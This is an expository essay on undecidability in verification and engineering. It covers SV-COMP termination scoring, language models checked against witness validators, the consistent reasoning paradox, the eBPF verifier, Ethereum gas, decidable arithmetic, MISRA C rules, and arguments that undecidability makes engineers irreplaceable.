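
A single wrong "terminates" cancels 16 correct ones. If a tool is right with probability p, answering "terminates" earns on average

2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32

points. This is positive only when p is above 32/34, or about 94%. At 90% confidence a guess loses 1.4 points on average, and at 98% it gains about 1.3. The threshold for "can run forever" is 16/17, which is the same 94%, if the evidence is certain to pass.

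The same calculation works for other decisions. If a right answer does b units of good and a wrong one does c units of harm, guessing is better than answering "don't know" when the probability p of being right is above c/(b + c). If one wrong "safe" does as much harm as 10,000 right ones do good, a guess needs to be about 99.99% reliable.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem before answering, are prone to giving confident, plausible answers that are wrong. A model that is 97% confident but right only 90% of the time will lose points by guessing.

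A tool that guesses at 95% confidence can do well in SV-COMP, but it is not a sound analyser. The contest does not require a confirmed proof for "terminates", because too few tools can check such proofs yet. PROTON, which came first in the termination category in 2025 and 2026, seems to take advantage of this. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) describes it as using a sound method to detect programs that can run forever and otherwise falling back on "high-confidence" checks that a program terminates.

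According to SV-COMP (2026), PROTON scored 3,368 points out of a possible 3,734 on this year's 2,146 termination programs. UAutomizer came second with 2,616 and AProVE third with 2,077. Graves-CPA, which chooses among other verification methods, scored −994, so it would have done better by answering "don't know" every time. It scored 1,507 on the largest group of programs but −115 on a group of 34, which requires at least four wrong answers. SV-COMP gives each group equal weight, so the small group's score made the total negative.

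Another SV-COMP category shows the effects of false alarms and of giving no answer. Tools must prove that a program never reaches a certain function, and all 6,789 programs in the category are correct. Infer, which took part without its developers' support, scored −104,028. Each false alarm loses 16 points, so Infer must have raised at least 6,502 of them, and its alarms on these programs meant almost nothing. Goblint, which uses abstract interpretation, avoided such losses but scored only 26 out of a possible 13,578. CPAchecker scored 8,628, so an automatic tool could prove many of the programs correct.

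### Language models as termination checkers

Sultan and colleagues gave five language models the 2,328 termination programs from SV-COMP 2025, about two-thirds of which always end. They told the models that wrong answers would lose points, that a wrong "terminates" would lose the most, and that declining to answer was allowed. A model that answered "can run forever" also had to supply a witness, a graph of program states containing an endless cycle. UAutomizer checked whether the program could follow that cycle.

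The researchers collected 20 answers per program from each model and scored them in two ways. The first used a single answer picked at random. The second picked ten answers, ignored any "don't know", and accepted a verdict only if the rest all agreed. Otherwise, the result was "don't know". The table gives average scores over 100 repetitions, out of a maximum of 4,079.

| Model or tool | One answer | Ten answers | "Don't know" with ten answers |
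|---|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 3,685 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 8% |
| UAutomizer | 3,334 | – | – |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 23% |
| AProVE | 2,219 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 30% |

Voting helped the weaker models most. With single answers, Qwen3-32B replied "don't know" only 2% of the time, and penalties for its mistakes cancelled nearly all the points it earned. Voting led it to withhold an answer on about another fifth of the programs, which raised its score by 2,670 points. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third in the 2025 contest, although neither was built for this task. The comparison doesn't account for computing resources, since the models ran on different hardware and voting takes ten answers per program.

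Agreement among ten answers is not a proof, because a model can make the same mistake ten times. The models' evidence was much weaker than their verdicts. When GPT-5 correctly answered "can run forever", only about 41% of its witnesses passed the check, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was similar. In most failures, the graph was well formed but did not describe a possible endless run. SV-COMP accepts a witness if any of several checkers confirms it, so 41% is probably a little low. If only 41% of correct verdicts score a point, answering "can run forever" gains points on average only when confidence is above 16/16.41, or about 97.5%.

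Sultan and colleagues also tried a simpler form of evidence, a formula for the inputs that make the program run forever. Consider this loop:

```
x = read_number()
while x % 2 == 0:
    x = x + 2
```

The formula is "x is even", because adding 2 to an even number gives another even number. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a correct formula 87% of the time at the first attempt and a valid graph 80% of the time. On 40 harder programs involving products and squares, its formulas were correct 77% of the time. Its errors typically came from missing a condition before the loop or finding only some of the inputs that make the loop run forever.

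The programs are public, so the models may have been trained on some of them. Sultan and colleagues argue against this explanation partly because scores fell on longer programs, but that could also happen if the models had memorized long programs less well. Their better evidence is that changing the names of functions and variables in another set of programs made no difference. GPT-5 failed on about 15% of programs with several threads running at once, but almost never on simple loops. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

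Combining a model with a checker gives a sound procedure. The model proposes a witness, and the system reports "can run forever" if the checker confirms it and "don't know" otherwise, so the guarantee depends only on the checker. With one attempt per program, GPT-5 would have settled about 41% of the programs that can run forever. For programs that always end, the model could similarly propose a ranking function, and the checker could test whether it falls at every pass.

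### The consistent reasoning paradox

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) argue that any AI with human-like intelligence must sometimes be wrong or say "I don't know". They call reasoning consistent if it answers a problem correctly however the problem is worded. Their paradox is that an AI can be right about every problem in a collection when each has one fixed wording, but an AI that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often.

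In one example, a patient, Jen, needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. The goal is to choose how long each should last so that the total time is as short as possible. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, Jen should have only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any split of the dose takes the same time.

The difficulty comes from how the rates are given. Bastounis and colleagues allow a number in a question to be given as a program that calculates it to any requested accuracy. On input n, the program returns a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the number. Many programs describe the same number. For example, one program for 1 always returns 1, and another returns 1 − 10⁻ⁿ.

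To see how the paradox arises, let a₂ be ½ and let a₁ be either ½ or ½ ± 2⁻ᵏ for some whole number k. Suppose first that each value of a₁ has only one permitted program. An AI can then always answer correctly. It stores the program for ½ and answers "two seconds of treatment 1" when given that program. For any other permitted program, it calculates a₁ more and more accurately until it can tell which treatment is faster.

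Now suppose that the AI must accept every program for a₁ and always answer. We can write a program for a₁ that contains the AI's own code and runs it on this very question. Until the AI answers, the program returns ½. If the AI answers after t steps, the program changes its output according to the answer:

- If the AI gives treatment 1 at least half the time, a₁ becomes ½ − 2⁻ᵗ, so Jen should have had only treatment 2.
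- If the AI gives treatment 1 less than half the time, a₁ becomes ½ + 2⁻ᵗ, so Jen should have had only treatment 1.

The change is small enough that the earlier outputs were still accurate, so the program still describes a single number. The AI's answer is wrong either way. This argument applies the trick from the program contrary to a number. Bastounis and colleagues emphasise that their proof is not a reduction from the halting problem and that the problems they use are strictly easier than halting.

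The mistake is harmless in this example. If the AI takes a hundred steps to answer, the two rates differ by less than 10⁻³⁰, and no clock could measure the time Jen loses. The durations are wrong by a second or more, but the total time is almost exactly right.

The theorem assumes that the AI is a Turing machine, that it accepts questions of any length, that the questions may give numbers as programs that compute them, and that it always answers. If the rates are given as ordinary fractions instead, a short calculation settles every case. The paradox therefore does not explain why chatbots make mistakes in everyday arithmetic. Bastounis and colleagues show ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude failing on questions of this type, but a model can fail on a hard question for many other reasons.

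The question that an AI fails on has to contain the part of the AI's code that answers such questions. Bastounis and colleagues calculate that, in the programming language MATLAB, the question need be only about 3,300 characters longer than that code. One might object that a human-like AI need not accept a question too long for any person to read. They reply that a person with a scroll bar could find the last digit of a string of any length. This shows that people can answer some extremely long questions, but not that they would try to answer all of them. A sensible person faced with thousands of pages of code would say "I don't know", which the theorem allows.

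They also prove that no algorithm can reliably detect the AI's mistakes, even with access to a correct solution. Suppose the AI recommends only treatment 1 and the correct solution uses only treatment 2. If the rates are equal, both answers are right, so comparing them does not reveal whether the AI made a mistake.

Letting a checker make random choices does not help, because if it has a better than even chance of being right on each question in a collection, an ordinary checker can be right on all of them. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a human-level AI "cannot be 'almost sure'". This goes too far, because their theorem is about guarantees that cover every question in a collection. It does not rule out a checker that correctly answers 95% of the questions people ask.

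Some correct answers also have no proof. For example, a program for a₁ could return a number slightly below ½ if it finds a contradiction in ZFC, and ½ otherwise. If ZFC is consistent, "only treatment 1" is a correct answer, but ZFC cannot prove that it is correct, because the proof would also show that ZFC is consistent.

An AI that may return "I don't know" can avoid giving wrong answers. It takes a question and a time limit, and calculates both rates more and more accurately until it can tell them apart or the time runs out. If it can tell them apart, it gives the right answer with a proof. Otherwise it returns "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues prove that it needs the time limit, because no algorithm can recognise in advance all the questions that it will never settle. If the rates differ, a long enough limit always produces the right answer. If they are equal, the AI returns "I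 don't know" however long it has, even though any split would have been correct.

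## Restricting programs and questions so that an answer is guaranteed

A designer who needs an answer every time can narrow the problem instead of accepting "don't know". One way is to allow only programs that pass a check or stop at a set limit. Another is to ask only questions from a family that some algorithm can always answer.

### Languages in which every program halts

In 1967 Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie described a small programming language called LOOP. Its only kind of loop repeats a block of instructions n times, where n is fixed before the loop starts. Functions cannot call themselves. Every LOOP program therefore halts, and a compiler can enforce these rules by checking the program's text before it runs.

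Such a compiler would reject the earlier version of Euclid's method, which uses a while loop, even though that loop always ends. To get it accepted, the programmer has to supply a limit on the number of passes:

```
def gcd(a, b):
    for i in range(b):        # b passes, fixed at the start
        if b > 0:
            a, b = b, a % b
    return a
```

The earlier ranking function for this loop shows that b passes are always enough. Starting from 48 and 18, the loop finds the answer in three passes and the other fifteen do nothing. A language can avoid this waste by letting loops stop early, which never prevents a program from halting. The Collatz loop is harder to rewrite because nobody knows a limit that is high enough for every starting number.

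Some functions that always give an answer have no LOOP program. Ackermann's function is one, because it grows too fast for any fixed nesting of such loops. More flexible languages let a function call itself if some ranking falls with every call. Lean, one such language, accepts Ackermann's function because each call uses a pair of numbers that comes earlier in dictionary order.

As Rice showed, other questions about programs can be undecidable even when every program halts. This includes questions about LOOP programs, because the earlier program R, which returns 7 if P halts within n steps, needs only a loop of n passes and so can be written as a LOOP program. Proposals to make AI safe by building only systems that always halt face the same difficulty.

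### What such a language must leave out

However flexible its rules are, a language in which every program halts must leave out some computable function that always gives an answer. Consider the programs in the language that take a whole number and return a whole number. If a compiler can recognise valid programs, an algorithm can list them as P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Now define

d(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1

We can compute d(n) by finding the nth program on the list, running it on n and adding 1. Every program on the list halts, so d always gives an answer. But if some program Pₖ computed d, then Pₖ(k) would equal Pₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible. So no program in the language computes d.

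In an ordinary language this causes no contradiction, because Pₖ can run forever on input k and never return a number.

The language cannot contain its own interpreter either. An interpreter would take n and x and return Pₙ(x), so a programmer could write a program for d by giving the interpreter n for both inputs and adding 1 to the result. Adding d to the language as a new instruction does not solve the problem, because the larger language is missing another function.

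The missing functions rarely matter in practice. If an ordinary program computes a function in at most 2ⁿ steps on input n, or even in a tower of n twos, a LOOP program can compute the same function by simulating that program for that many steps. Functions that take longer are out of reach in practice for all but the smallest inputs. The main burden falls on the programmer, who has to find a limit or a ranking that the compiler can check.

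### The eBPF verifier

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls the hardware. Linux lets people load small programs into the running kernel through a system called eBPF, for example to inspect network packets as they arrive. An endless loop in one of these programs could freeze the whole computer. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains that a component called the verifier checks every program when somebody tries to load it. If a program fails the check, the kernel does not load it.

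Like the range analysis described earlier, the verifier tracks a range for each variable, but it follows the possible paths through the program separately. In an example from eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, a value between 10 and 30 reaches the test "is it greater than 20?". The verifier continues with 21 to 30 on one path and 10 to 20 on the other. It rejects the program unless it can show that every path ends and uses only permitted memory. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier*, the verifier skips a path if it has already accepted a more general case at the same point in the program.

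The verifier has to finish too, so it gives up after examining 1 million instructions. An instruction inside a loop counts again on each pass. Examining a million instructions takes about a tenth of a second on a typical machine, according to the patch that set this limit, the Linux kernel mailing list's *bpf* (2019). The Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A* lists other limits, including 512 bytes of stack (temporary working memory) and, for users without special privileges, 4,096 instructions per program.

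A harmless program can easily exceed the limit of 1 million. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* gives the example of a loop that scans a packet byte by byte:

```
for i in range(packet.length):    # length can be up to 65,535
    inspect(packet[i])
```

If each pass takes 20 instructions, the verifier would have to examine about 1.3 million instructions, so it rejects the program. The suggested fix is to scan only the first 100 bytes, which reduces the count to a few thousand. Those bytes are often enough, but a filter looking for an attack would miss anything after them. Since version 5.17, Linux has also had a built-in loop function that stops after at most about 8 million passes. The verifier does not have to check each pass separately, so a program can use this function to scan the whole packet.

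Nested loops reach the limit sooner, since a loop of 1,000 passes inside another makes a million passes. A possible remedy is to check a loop once for the counter's whole range, such as 0 to 999, instead of once per pass (Zingerman, 2026, *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier*). In tests on 6,705 programs, 382 needed more than 10,000 instructions of checking, and the new method more than halved the work for 89 of these. But it rejected 38 programs that the existing verifier accepts. The kernel's developers guarantee that new versions will accept every program that older versions accepted, so they would have to fix this before releasing the method.

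Another proposal, posted to the Linux kernel mailing list in November 2025, would have an ordinary program outside the kernel search for a proof whenever the verifier could not settle a condition. The kernel would then only have to check the proof.

The verifier guarantees that each run of an eBPF program ends, but a computation spread over many runs may not end, because eBPF programs can keep data between runs. LWN, a news site about Linux, reports that the eBPF developer Alexei Starovoitov considers the system already Turing-complete, meaning that it can imitate any Turing machine. This is compatible with the guarantee if the imitation is spread over many runs.

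### Gas on Ethereum

Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a shared record of accounts. Anyone can add a program, called a smart contract, which other people run by sending a transaction. Many computers repeat each run, so an endless loop would hold up all of them. Ethereum allows loops of any kind but charges for every operation in units called gas. The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit, and the run stops if it reaches that limit.

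*Gas and fees*, on Ethereum's official website, describes a contract that stores the number 42. The transaction costs 21,000 gas to start, storing the number costs 22,100, and the other steps cost very little. With a gas limit of 50,000, the run finishes and the sender gets back about 6,900 gas. With a limit of 40,000, the gas runs out when the contract tries to store the number. The network undoes any changes, and the sender still pays for all 40,000 gas, even though the contract was harmless and had almost finished.

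The network guarantees that a run will stop and that an unfinished run will leave no changes behind. It does not predict whether a contract will halt, and the busy beaver results show that no computable rule could choose a limit that is always high enough.

The network also has its own limits. *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed a cap of 16,777,216 gas per transaction, which Ethereum has since adopted. The network rejects any transaction with a higher gas limit before running it. A club that wanted to store a new entry for each of 1,000 members would need at least 22.1 million gas, so it would have to split the job between transactions. If the second transaction failed, the entries from the first would remain.

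The transactions in an Ethereum block can currently use at most 60 million gas in total. According to The Defiant's *Glamsterdam Upgrade Set to Triple Ethereum's Execution Capacity*, developers want to raise this limit to at least 200 million after the Glamsterdam upgrade. The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the Platåberget Testnet* (2026) warns that the upgrade will break any tool that relies on a fixed maximum gas limit. The developers postponed a test of the upgrade in October, and Chowdhary (2026) reported in *Ethereum Delays Glamsterdam Hoodi Test, Pausing 200M Gas Aim* that it had no launch date.

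### Which questions about numbers are decidable

Restricting the questions instead of the programs can also guarantee an answer. Presburger's axioms for adding whole numbers prove or disprove every statement in their language, so an algorithm can decide any such statement by listing proofs until one settles it. For example, it can establish that coins worth 3 and 5 can make every amount from 8 upwards. The language allows multiplication by a fixed number, since 3x is x + x + x, but not multiplication of two unknowns. However, in 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that every method for deciding these statements needs at least doubly exponential time on some of them.

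Alfred Tarski found a decision method for the real numbers that lets unknowns be multiplied as well as added. It works by removing "there is" and "for every" one at a time. For example, the statement "there is a real number x such that x² + bx + c = 0" is true exactly when b² − 4c ≥ 0, which no longer mentions x. Once every such phrase is gone, only comparisons between known numbers remain, and a program can check those.

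No algorithm can decide every statement about whole numbers that involves both addition and multiplication. In 1900 Hilbert asked, as the tenth in a list of problems, for a procedure to decide whether any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. The digits of a whole number can record a program's entire run, and equations can require each stage of the record to follow from the one before. In 1961 Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson showed how to do this with equations that also allow unknown exponents, as in 2ˣ. Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 by using the Fibonacci numbers, which grow exponentially, to replace the unknown exponents with polynomials. An algorithm can therefore translate any program and input into a polynomial equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when the program halts.

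The same translation fails for real numbers because Tarski's language cannot express "x is a whole number". His method removes the "there is" and "for every" phrases, which reduces any condition on x in that language to a combination of finitely many polynomial comparisons. The truth of such a combination can change at only finitely many points, while the truth of "x is a whole number" changes at infinitely many.

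A design question can become undecidable in the same way. Suppose an engineer wants two square arrays of solar panels, with sides x and y, and the first must have exactly twice the area of the second, so x² = 2y². If the sides can have any length, y = 10 and x = 10√2 (about 14.14) will work. But if the arrays consist of whole, identical square panels, no exact design exists, because √2 is not a ratio of whole numbers. The closest designs miss by a single panel. For example, an array with 99 panels on each side has 9,801 panels, while twice the number in an array with 70 on each side is 9,800.

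This one equation is easy to settle either way. The change is in the general problem, which is to determine, for any list of polynomial requirements, whether some design meets them all:

| Quantities in the design | Unknowns only added or multiplied by fixed numbers | Unknowns also multiplied together |
|---|---|---|
| Any real number | Decidable | Decidable |
| Any whole number | Decidable | Undecidable |
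| Whole numbers up to a fixed maximum | Decidable | Decidable |

### Building the restriction into a compiler

*Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) proposes a compiler that works out the conditions a program must meet to be safe and, where it can, turns them into decidable questions. Suppose a program adds up N numbers, each no larger than B, and has room to store a total of up to K. The total fits if N × B ≤ K. If N is fixed at 1,000, the condition becomes 1,000 × B ≤ K, which a decision procedure for whole-number addition can settle because it doesn't multiply unknowns together. If N and B are both unknown, the condition does multiply two unknowns, and that procedure doesn't cover it.

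The compiler would also check units. It would accept the subtraction F − m × a, because a mass times an acceleration is a force, but reject the formula if the programmer had used a velocity instead of an acceleration.

The name "decidable by construction" slightly overstates the guarantee. The compiler must find a value for B before it can check that N × B ≤ K, and for some loops it can't. Haynes's design then reports the missing information at the point where the program needs it. The system therefore sometimes fails to reach an answer, but it identifies a specific fact that the programmer may be able to supply.

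### Restriction or "don't know"?

Restriction suits new programs whose authors can change them. The eBPF verifier is in effect a sound analyser that rejects any program it cannot prove safe. This makes sense because a bad program could crash the kernel, and the author of a rejected program can usually rewrite it. For a large body of existing code, rewriting may take more work than having people review the unsettled cases. Rewriting can also change what a program does, as with the filter that scans only 100 bytes.

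A limit enforced during the run, like gas, is a good choice if stopping early does no harm. Ethereum can undo an unfinished transaction, but a controller that has half closed a valve may not be able to undo that. Its designer should either show in advance that every computation fits within the limit or specify a safe action for the controller to take when time runs out.

For questions about numbers, the two approaches can work together. An engineer whose quantities must be whole numbers can first use Tarski's method to check whether a design exists in real numbers. If none does, no whole-number design exists either. If one does, the answer for whole numbers is still "don't know", as in the solar panel example.

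## Are some engineering decisions beyond every computable rule?

Several authors have argued that undecidability makes human engineers irreplaceable. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Engineers have to settle questions such as "is this design safe in all conditions?" and "is this the best version?"
2. Asked about every possible design, these questions are undecidable.
3. So no automatic rule answers them correctly for every design.
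4. So no automatic rule can replace the engineer.

If we assume unlimited memory, no computable rule is right about every design for software, or for machines whose behaviour depends on software. This is not true of all engineering. For example, Tarski's method can decide whether a steel frame is safe if its safety depends only on polynomial conditions on real-number lengths and loads. Even for software, the limit does not show that automated systems cannot replace engineers, because engineers do not judge every design correctly either.

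### Who makes the argument

Andreas Keller applies undecidability to programming in *Creativistic Philosophy* (2026), published by Against Professional Philosophy. Keller proves that no algorithm can recognise all the programs that halt on every input, and infers that none can check whether two programs are equivalent or whether a program meets its specification. An AI system that writes programs must therefore sometimes return a wrong program or none at all. Keller adds that, "unlike creative humans", such a system could never correct all of these failures on its own.

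The claim about AI has a short proof. Suppose we give the system the specification "print 1 if program P halts on input x, and print 0 if it does not". A correct program exists, because either `print(1)` or `print(0)` is correct. If the system always returned a correct program, we could run it and learn whether P halts on x. No algorithm can do this for every P and x, so the system must sometimes fail. A human programmer given the same specification would also have to find out whether P halts on x, and Keller gives no argument that people could always do so.

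The engineer Robert J. Marks II reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *Non-Computable You* (2022), he argues that AI will never replace "design engineers", because computers can only follow algorithms and people can do more. The book has chapters on Gödel and Turing, but Marks introduces the claim with the taste of a lemon, the pain of a broken wrist, and human creativity and understanding. None of these is an undecidable problem. Marks also accepts that engineers apply Newton's laws "algorithmically" when they design bridges and aeroplanes.

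Nadin (2017), in *"In folly ripe. In reason rotten"*, argues that people are not subject to the halting problem because they understand what they are doing, and stop when they have succeeded or see that they cannot. But a program with a timer stops too, and giving up does not answer whether some other program will ever stop. (Jonathan Bartlett has gone further and proposed modelling the mind as a halting oracle, according to Mind Matters' *Human intelligence as a halting oracle* (2018).)

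The Australian defence scientist Darryn Reid connects Gödel's second theorem with the limits of autonomous machines. His paper *Unpredictable Outcome in Unstructured Environments* (2016) argues that "fundamental uncertainty is underwritten by paradoxes" and that the number of deployable autonomous systems worthy of the name is "precisely zero". But most of the uncertainty such machines face comes from something simpler, missing measurements. For example, nobody knows whether a gust will hit a drone because nobody has measured the air ahead of it, and that would remain the case even if every true statement of arithmetic had a proof.

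A 2026 series of articles by the security company Pentera comes closest to an argument from all these theorems together. It covers Gödel's theorem, Radó's busy beaver function and other impossibility results, and finds that in each case no general procedure exists but a restricted one does, and "the restriction is supplied by someone outside the system".

The theorems support one another by ruling out different ways to check every program. Turing and Church showed that no checker is right about every program. Proofs cannot settle all the remaining cases, because Gödel showed that any fixed set of true axioms leaves some true safety claims unproved. Longer testing is not a general solution either, because Radó showed that no formula based on a program's size can give a sufficient testing time for every program.

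### The full employment theorem

An optimising compiler translates a program into a shorter or faster one that does the same thing, but no compiler can always find the shortest equivalent program. Computer scientists jokingly call this the "full employment theorem" because it implies that compiler writers will always have work.

Suppose that one could, and call it shrink. Given any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that takes no input, runs P on x, prints nothing, and stops if P stops. In a language such as Python, an empty file is a valid program that stops at once and prints nothing. If P halts on x, then Q does the same as the empty program, which is the shortest of all, so shrink must return it. If P runs forever on x, then Q never stops, so shrink must return something else. The following function would therefore decide halting:

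```
def halts(P, x):
    Q = silent_program(P, x)     # runs P on x and prints nothing
    return shrink(Q) == ""       # is the result the empty program?
```

No such function exists, so shrink cannot exist either. Every compiler that always finishes and never changes what a program does leaves some programs longer than necessary. Somebody can always improve such a compiler by adding a line that recognises one of these programs and returns a shorter equivalent.

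This shows that the work never ends, but not that people have to do it. A program could also search for pairs of programs that it can prove equivalent and add them to the compiler. Neither the program nor the people would ever finish. The theorem applies to any compiler people release, because that compiler is an algorithm.

Gregory Chaitin proved a related limit that applies to single programs. A program is minimal if it halts and no shorter program prints the same output. Every output has a minimal program, so there are infinitely many. Consider a search program that goes through all the proofs from ZFC until it finds a proof that some program of more than a million characters is minimal, then runs that program and prints its output. We can write this search program in far fewer than a million characters. If it found such a proof, it would print the same output as a minimal program longer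 than itself, which is impossible. So, assuming that ZFC proves only true statements, it never proves that a program of more than a million characters is minimal.

This is probably the best support for the idea that no computable rule can answer "is this the best version?", because it covers every large program and not just a few awkward ones. But it limits engineers equally if they insist on a proof from ZFC. In practice, they need a program that fits in a particular chip's memory, not the shortest possible one, and a computer can check that by measuring the program's length.

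### Assembling software from parts

Some software systems choose their own components from a library and later rearrange them to run faster or use less memory. Researchers have built one such web server from a library of 30 components. Wareham and de Haan (2022) study the general design problem in *Viable Algorithmic Options for Creating and Adapting Emergent Software Systems*. The requirements list inputs and the output each should produce. The goal is to find a system that meets all the requirements and does best on some measure, such as having the fewest components.

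No algorithm can correctly decide, for every library of components and every list of requirements, whether a system built from the library can meet the requirements. Suppose the only available component runs a program P on an input x and then gives the required output. The finished system meets the requirement exactly when P halts on x, so an algorithm that could always decide whether the requirements can be met would also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

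If every system must finish within a reasonable time limit, an algorithm can try all the combinations, but there may be far too many. Wareham and de Haan show that, if some widely believed conjectures hold, no fast method is right on every instance. Limiting the number of components in the library does not help on its own, but certain combinations of limits make the problem manageable.

Wareham and de Haan want software engineers to "break" these results by suggesting further restrictions that real systems already meet. They reject the "bleak interpretation" that software cannot be trusted to design software as contrary to their intent.

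### Undecidable rules in MISRA C

Engineers already work with undecidable questions routinely. MISRA, a collaboration of manufacturers, suppliers and consultants, publishes the MISRA C rules for writing critical software. According to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*, it began when Ford and Land Rover noticed that they were separately writing guidelines for the C programs in their cars. The first edition came out in 1998, and the current one, MISRA C:2025, in March 2025.

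The standard labels each rule as decidable or undecidable and also gives it a category. A project may never depart from a mandatory rule, may depart from a required rule only with a formal deviation, and should follow an advisory rule as far as is reasonably practical. The 2012 figures below come from Bagnara and colleagues. The 2025 figures are counted from AdaCore's *MISRA C*, which lists the rules for users of a checking tool.

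| | 2012 edition, as amended | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 158 | 201 |
| Undecidable rules | 37 (23%) | 51 (25%) |
| – mandatory | 11 | 16 |
| – required | 22 | 32 |
| – advisory | 4 | 3 |

The 2025 edition also has 22 directives, which are guidelines that nobody can check from the code and compiler alone. Most of the newly added undecidable rules are about programs that run several threads at once. Checking Rule 17.9, another new undecidable rule, is almost the halting problem, because the rule requires that a function declared as never returning does not return.

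Rule 9.1 is a mandatory rule that bans reading a local variable before the program has given it a value. Here is a fragment of C that may break it:

```
int speed;
if (sensor_ok()) {
    speed = read_sensor();
}
set_brakes(speed);
```

If the sensor fails, the program passes whatever number happens to be in memory to the brakes. This can happen only if sensor_ok() can return "false", and whether it can could depend on any amount of other code. The earlier reduction for division by zero also proves this rule undecidable if each inserted division is replaced with a read of an unset variable.

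A sound analyser reports this fragment unless it can prove that the sensor check always succeeds. The programmer can avoid the question by following a stricter rule and giving every local variable a value where it is declared, as in `int speed = 0;`. A tool can check this from the program's text alone. Bagnara and colleagues point out that two major compilers, GCC and Clang, can now add such values automatically, with at most a negligible loss of speed.

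The change satisfies Rule 9.1 but may not make the car safe, because 0 could be a dangerous speed to give the brakes when the sensor has failed. A person or a program still has to work out what the brakes should do in that case, and that problem has nothing to do with undecidability.

Bagnara and colleagues think many of the 37 undecidable rules in the 2012 edition are undecidable for no good reason. They found substitutes for 25 of them, each of which catches every violation but also flags some harmless code. Rule 22.5, for example, bans a certain use of file pointers except in code that the program can never reach. Detecting unreachable code is undecidable, and a programmer gains nothing from being allowed to misuse a pointer there. Without the exception, a tool could search for every such use.

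Testing can settle whether a particular program follows some of the other rules. Rule 2.1, for example, bans code that can never run. If tests on the complete system execute every statement at least once, they prove that the program complies, even though no algorithm can decide the question for all programs.

Tool makers advertise how many of the rules their tools support. AbsInt's *Astrée and RuleChecker release 25.04* reports that the analyser Astrée supports 222 of the 223, counting directives as rules. When a rule is undecidable, a tool that supports it must still raise false alarms, miss violations or leave some cases unsettled, and a buyer needs to know which of these it does.

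### How a deviation works

A project that breaks a required rule must record a formal deviation and justify it. The developer's convenience is not enough, and Bagnara and colleagues list the acceptable reasons: better code quality, access to hardware, and the use of suitably qualified code from elsewhere.

Rule 2.2 bans operations whose removal would change nothing. Nobody can prove that a large program complies, so an honest team has to file a deviation even if it has found no violations. None of the acceptable reasons for a deviation covers this case. Bagnara and colleagues suggest a justification like this: reviewers are confident that they have not missed any sign of a logical error, and timing tests show that any useless operations slow the program negligibly.

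They also proposed replacing the rule with a directive to keep unjustified code of this kind to a minimum. The 2025 edition still lists the rule as required and undecidable, but it turned a rule about language extensions into a directive, as they had also recommended.

The signature on this deviation records that somebody considers the remaining risk small enough, based on reviews and tests. It does not settle the undecidable question.

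### Settling one design

A manufacturer needs one brake controller that is safe and works, not a verdict on every possible controller, and no undecidability theorem prevents a program from finding one. So the fact that no rule is right about every design doesn't show that this decision needs a person, contrary to the argument for irreplaceable engineers. The software writer Hillel Wayne makes a similar point in *What does "Undecidable" mean, anyway*, where he corrects the common belief that nobody can ever tell whether a program will halt without running it.

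An engineer can also change the design. If an analyser cannot prove that a loop ends, the engineer can add a limit on the number of passes. If the range of a sensor reading is unclear, the engineer can add a line that rejects extreme values. An automatic system can do the same:

```
def find_design(requirements, time_limit):
    while time_used() < time_limit:
        design = propose_design(requirements)
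        if prove_safe(design, time_left()):
            return design
    return "no approved design"
```

This procedure always stops if each step respects the time limit. It never approves an unsafe design if the proofs are correct and their assumptions about the world are true. It will pass over many safe designs that it cannot prove safe, but that does not matter as long as it finds one that is good enough. A language model, a random search or a person could propose the designs.

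Hein and Condat proposed a more ambitious version, a self-rewriting design program that would combine components, add detail and verify the result, and could test prototypes in a simulation. The proposal was only theoretical in 2018, but it shows that designing does not obviously require a step that no program could take.

Pentera is right that people chose the restrictions in most existing systems, such as the million-instruction limit after which the eBPF verifier gives up. But the theorems do not require a person to make such choices. A program could try several limits and keep the one that accepts the most useful software without slowing the computer too much.

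Engineers also accept risk. In a 2011 editorial, Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, wrote that engineering methods "do not provide mathematical guarantee, they provide confidence". He was discussing Terminator, a tool that proves programs halt. It cannot succeed on every program, but it handled many real ones and found subtle errors in Microsoft's software. Vardi's explanation was that most real programs that halt do so for simple reasons, because programmers rarely think of deep ones. This is a good reason for optimism about ordinary code, but not about code an attacker has written to defeat the checker.

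An automatic system can apply a standard of acceptable risk too. Suppose an emergency brake may fail at most once in 1,000 uses, and the manufacturer wants 95% confidence that it meets this limit. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the chance of passing 3,000 independent tests without a failure would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So a rule that accepts a brake only if it passes all 3,000 tests meets the standard, provided the tests resemble real use. A computer can run the tests and apply the rule, but it will sometimes accept a bad brake, as an engineer using the same standard would.

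The argument therefore holds automatic systems to a higher standard than engineers. No automatic system can give a correct answer for every possible design, but there is no evidence that any engineer can either. Undecidability does not prevent an automatic system from meeting a lower standard, such as a well-tested design with an acceptable risk. Because of the theorems, though, anyone who approves designs needs a plan for the cases that a checker cannot settle, which could be to ask a person, reject the design or try another checker.

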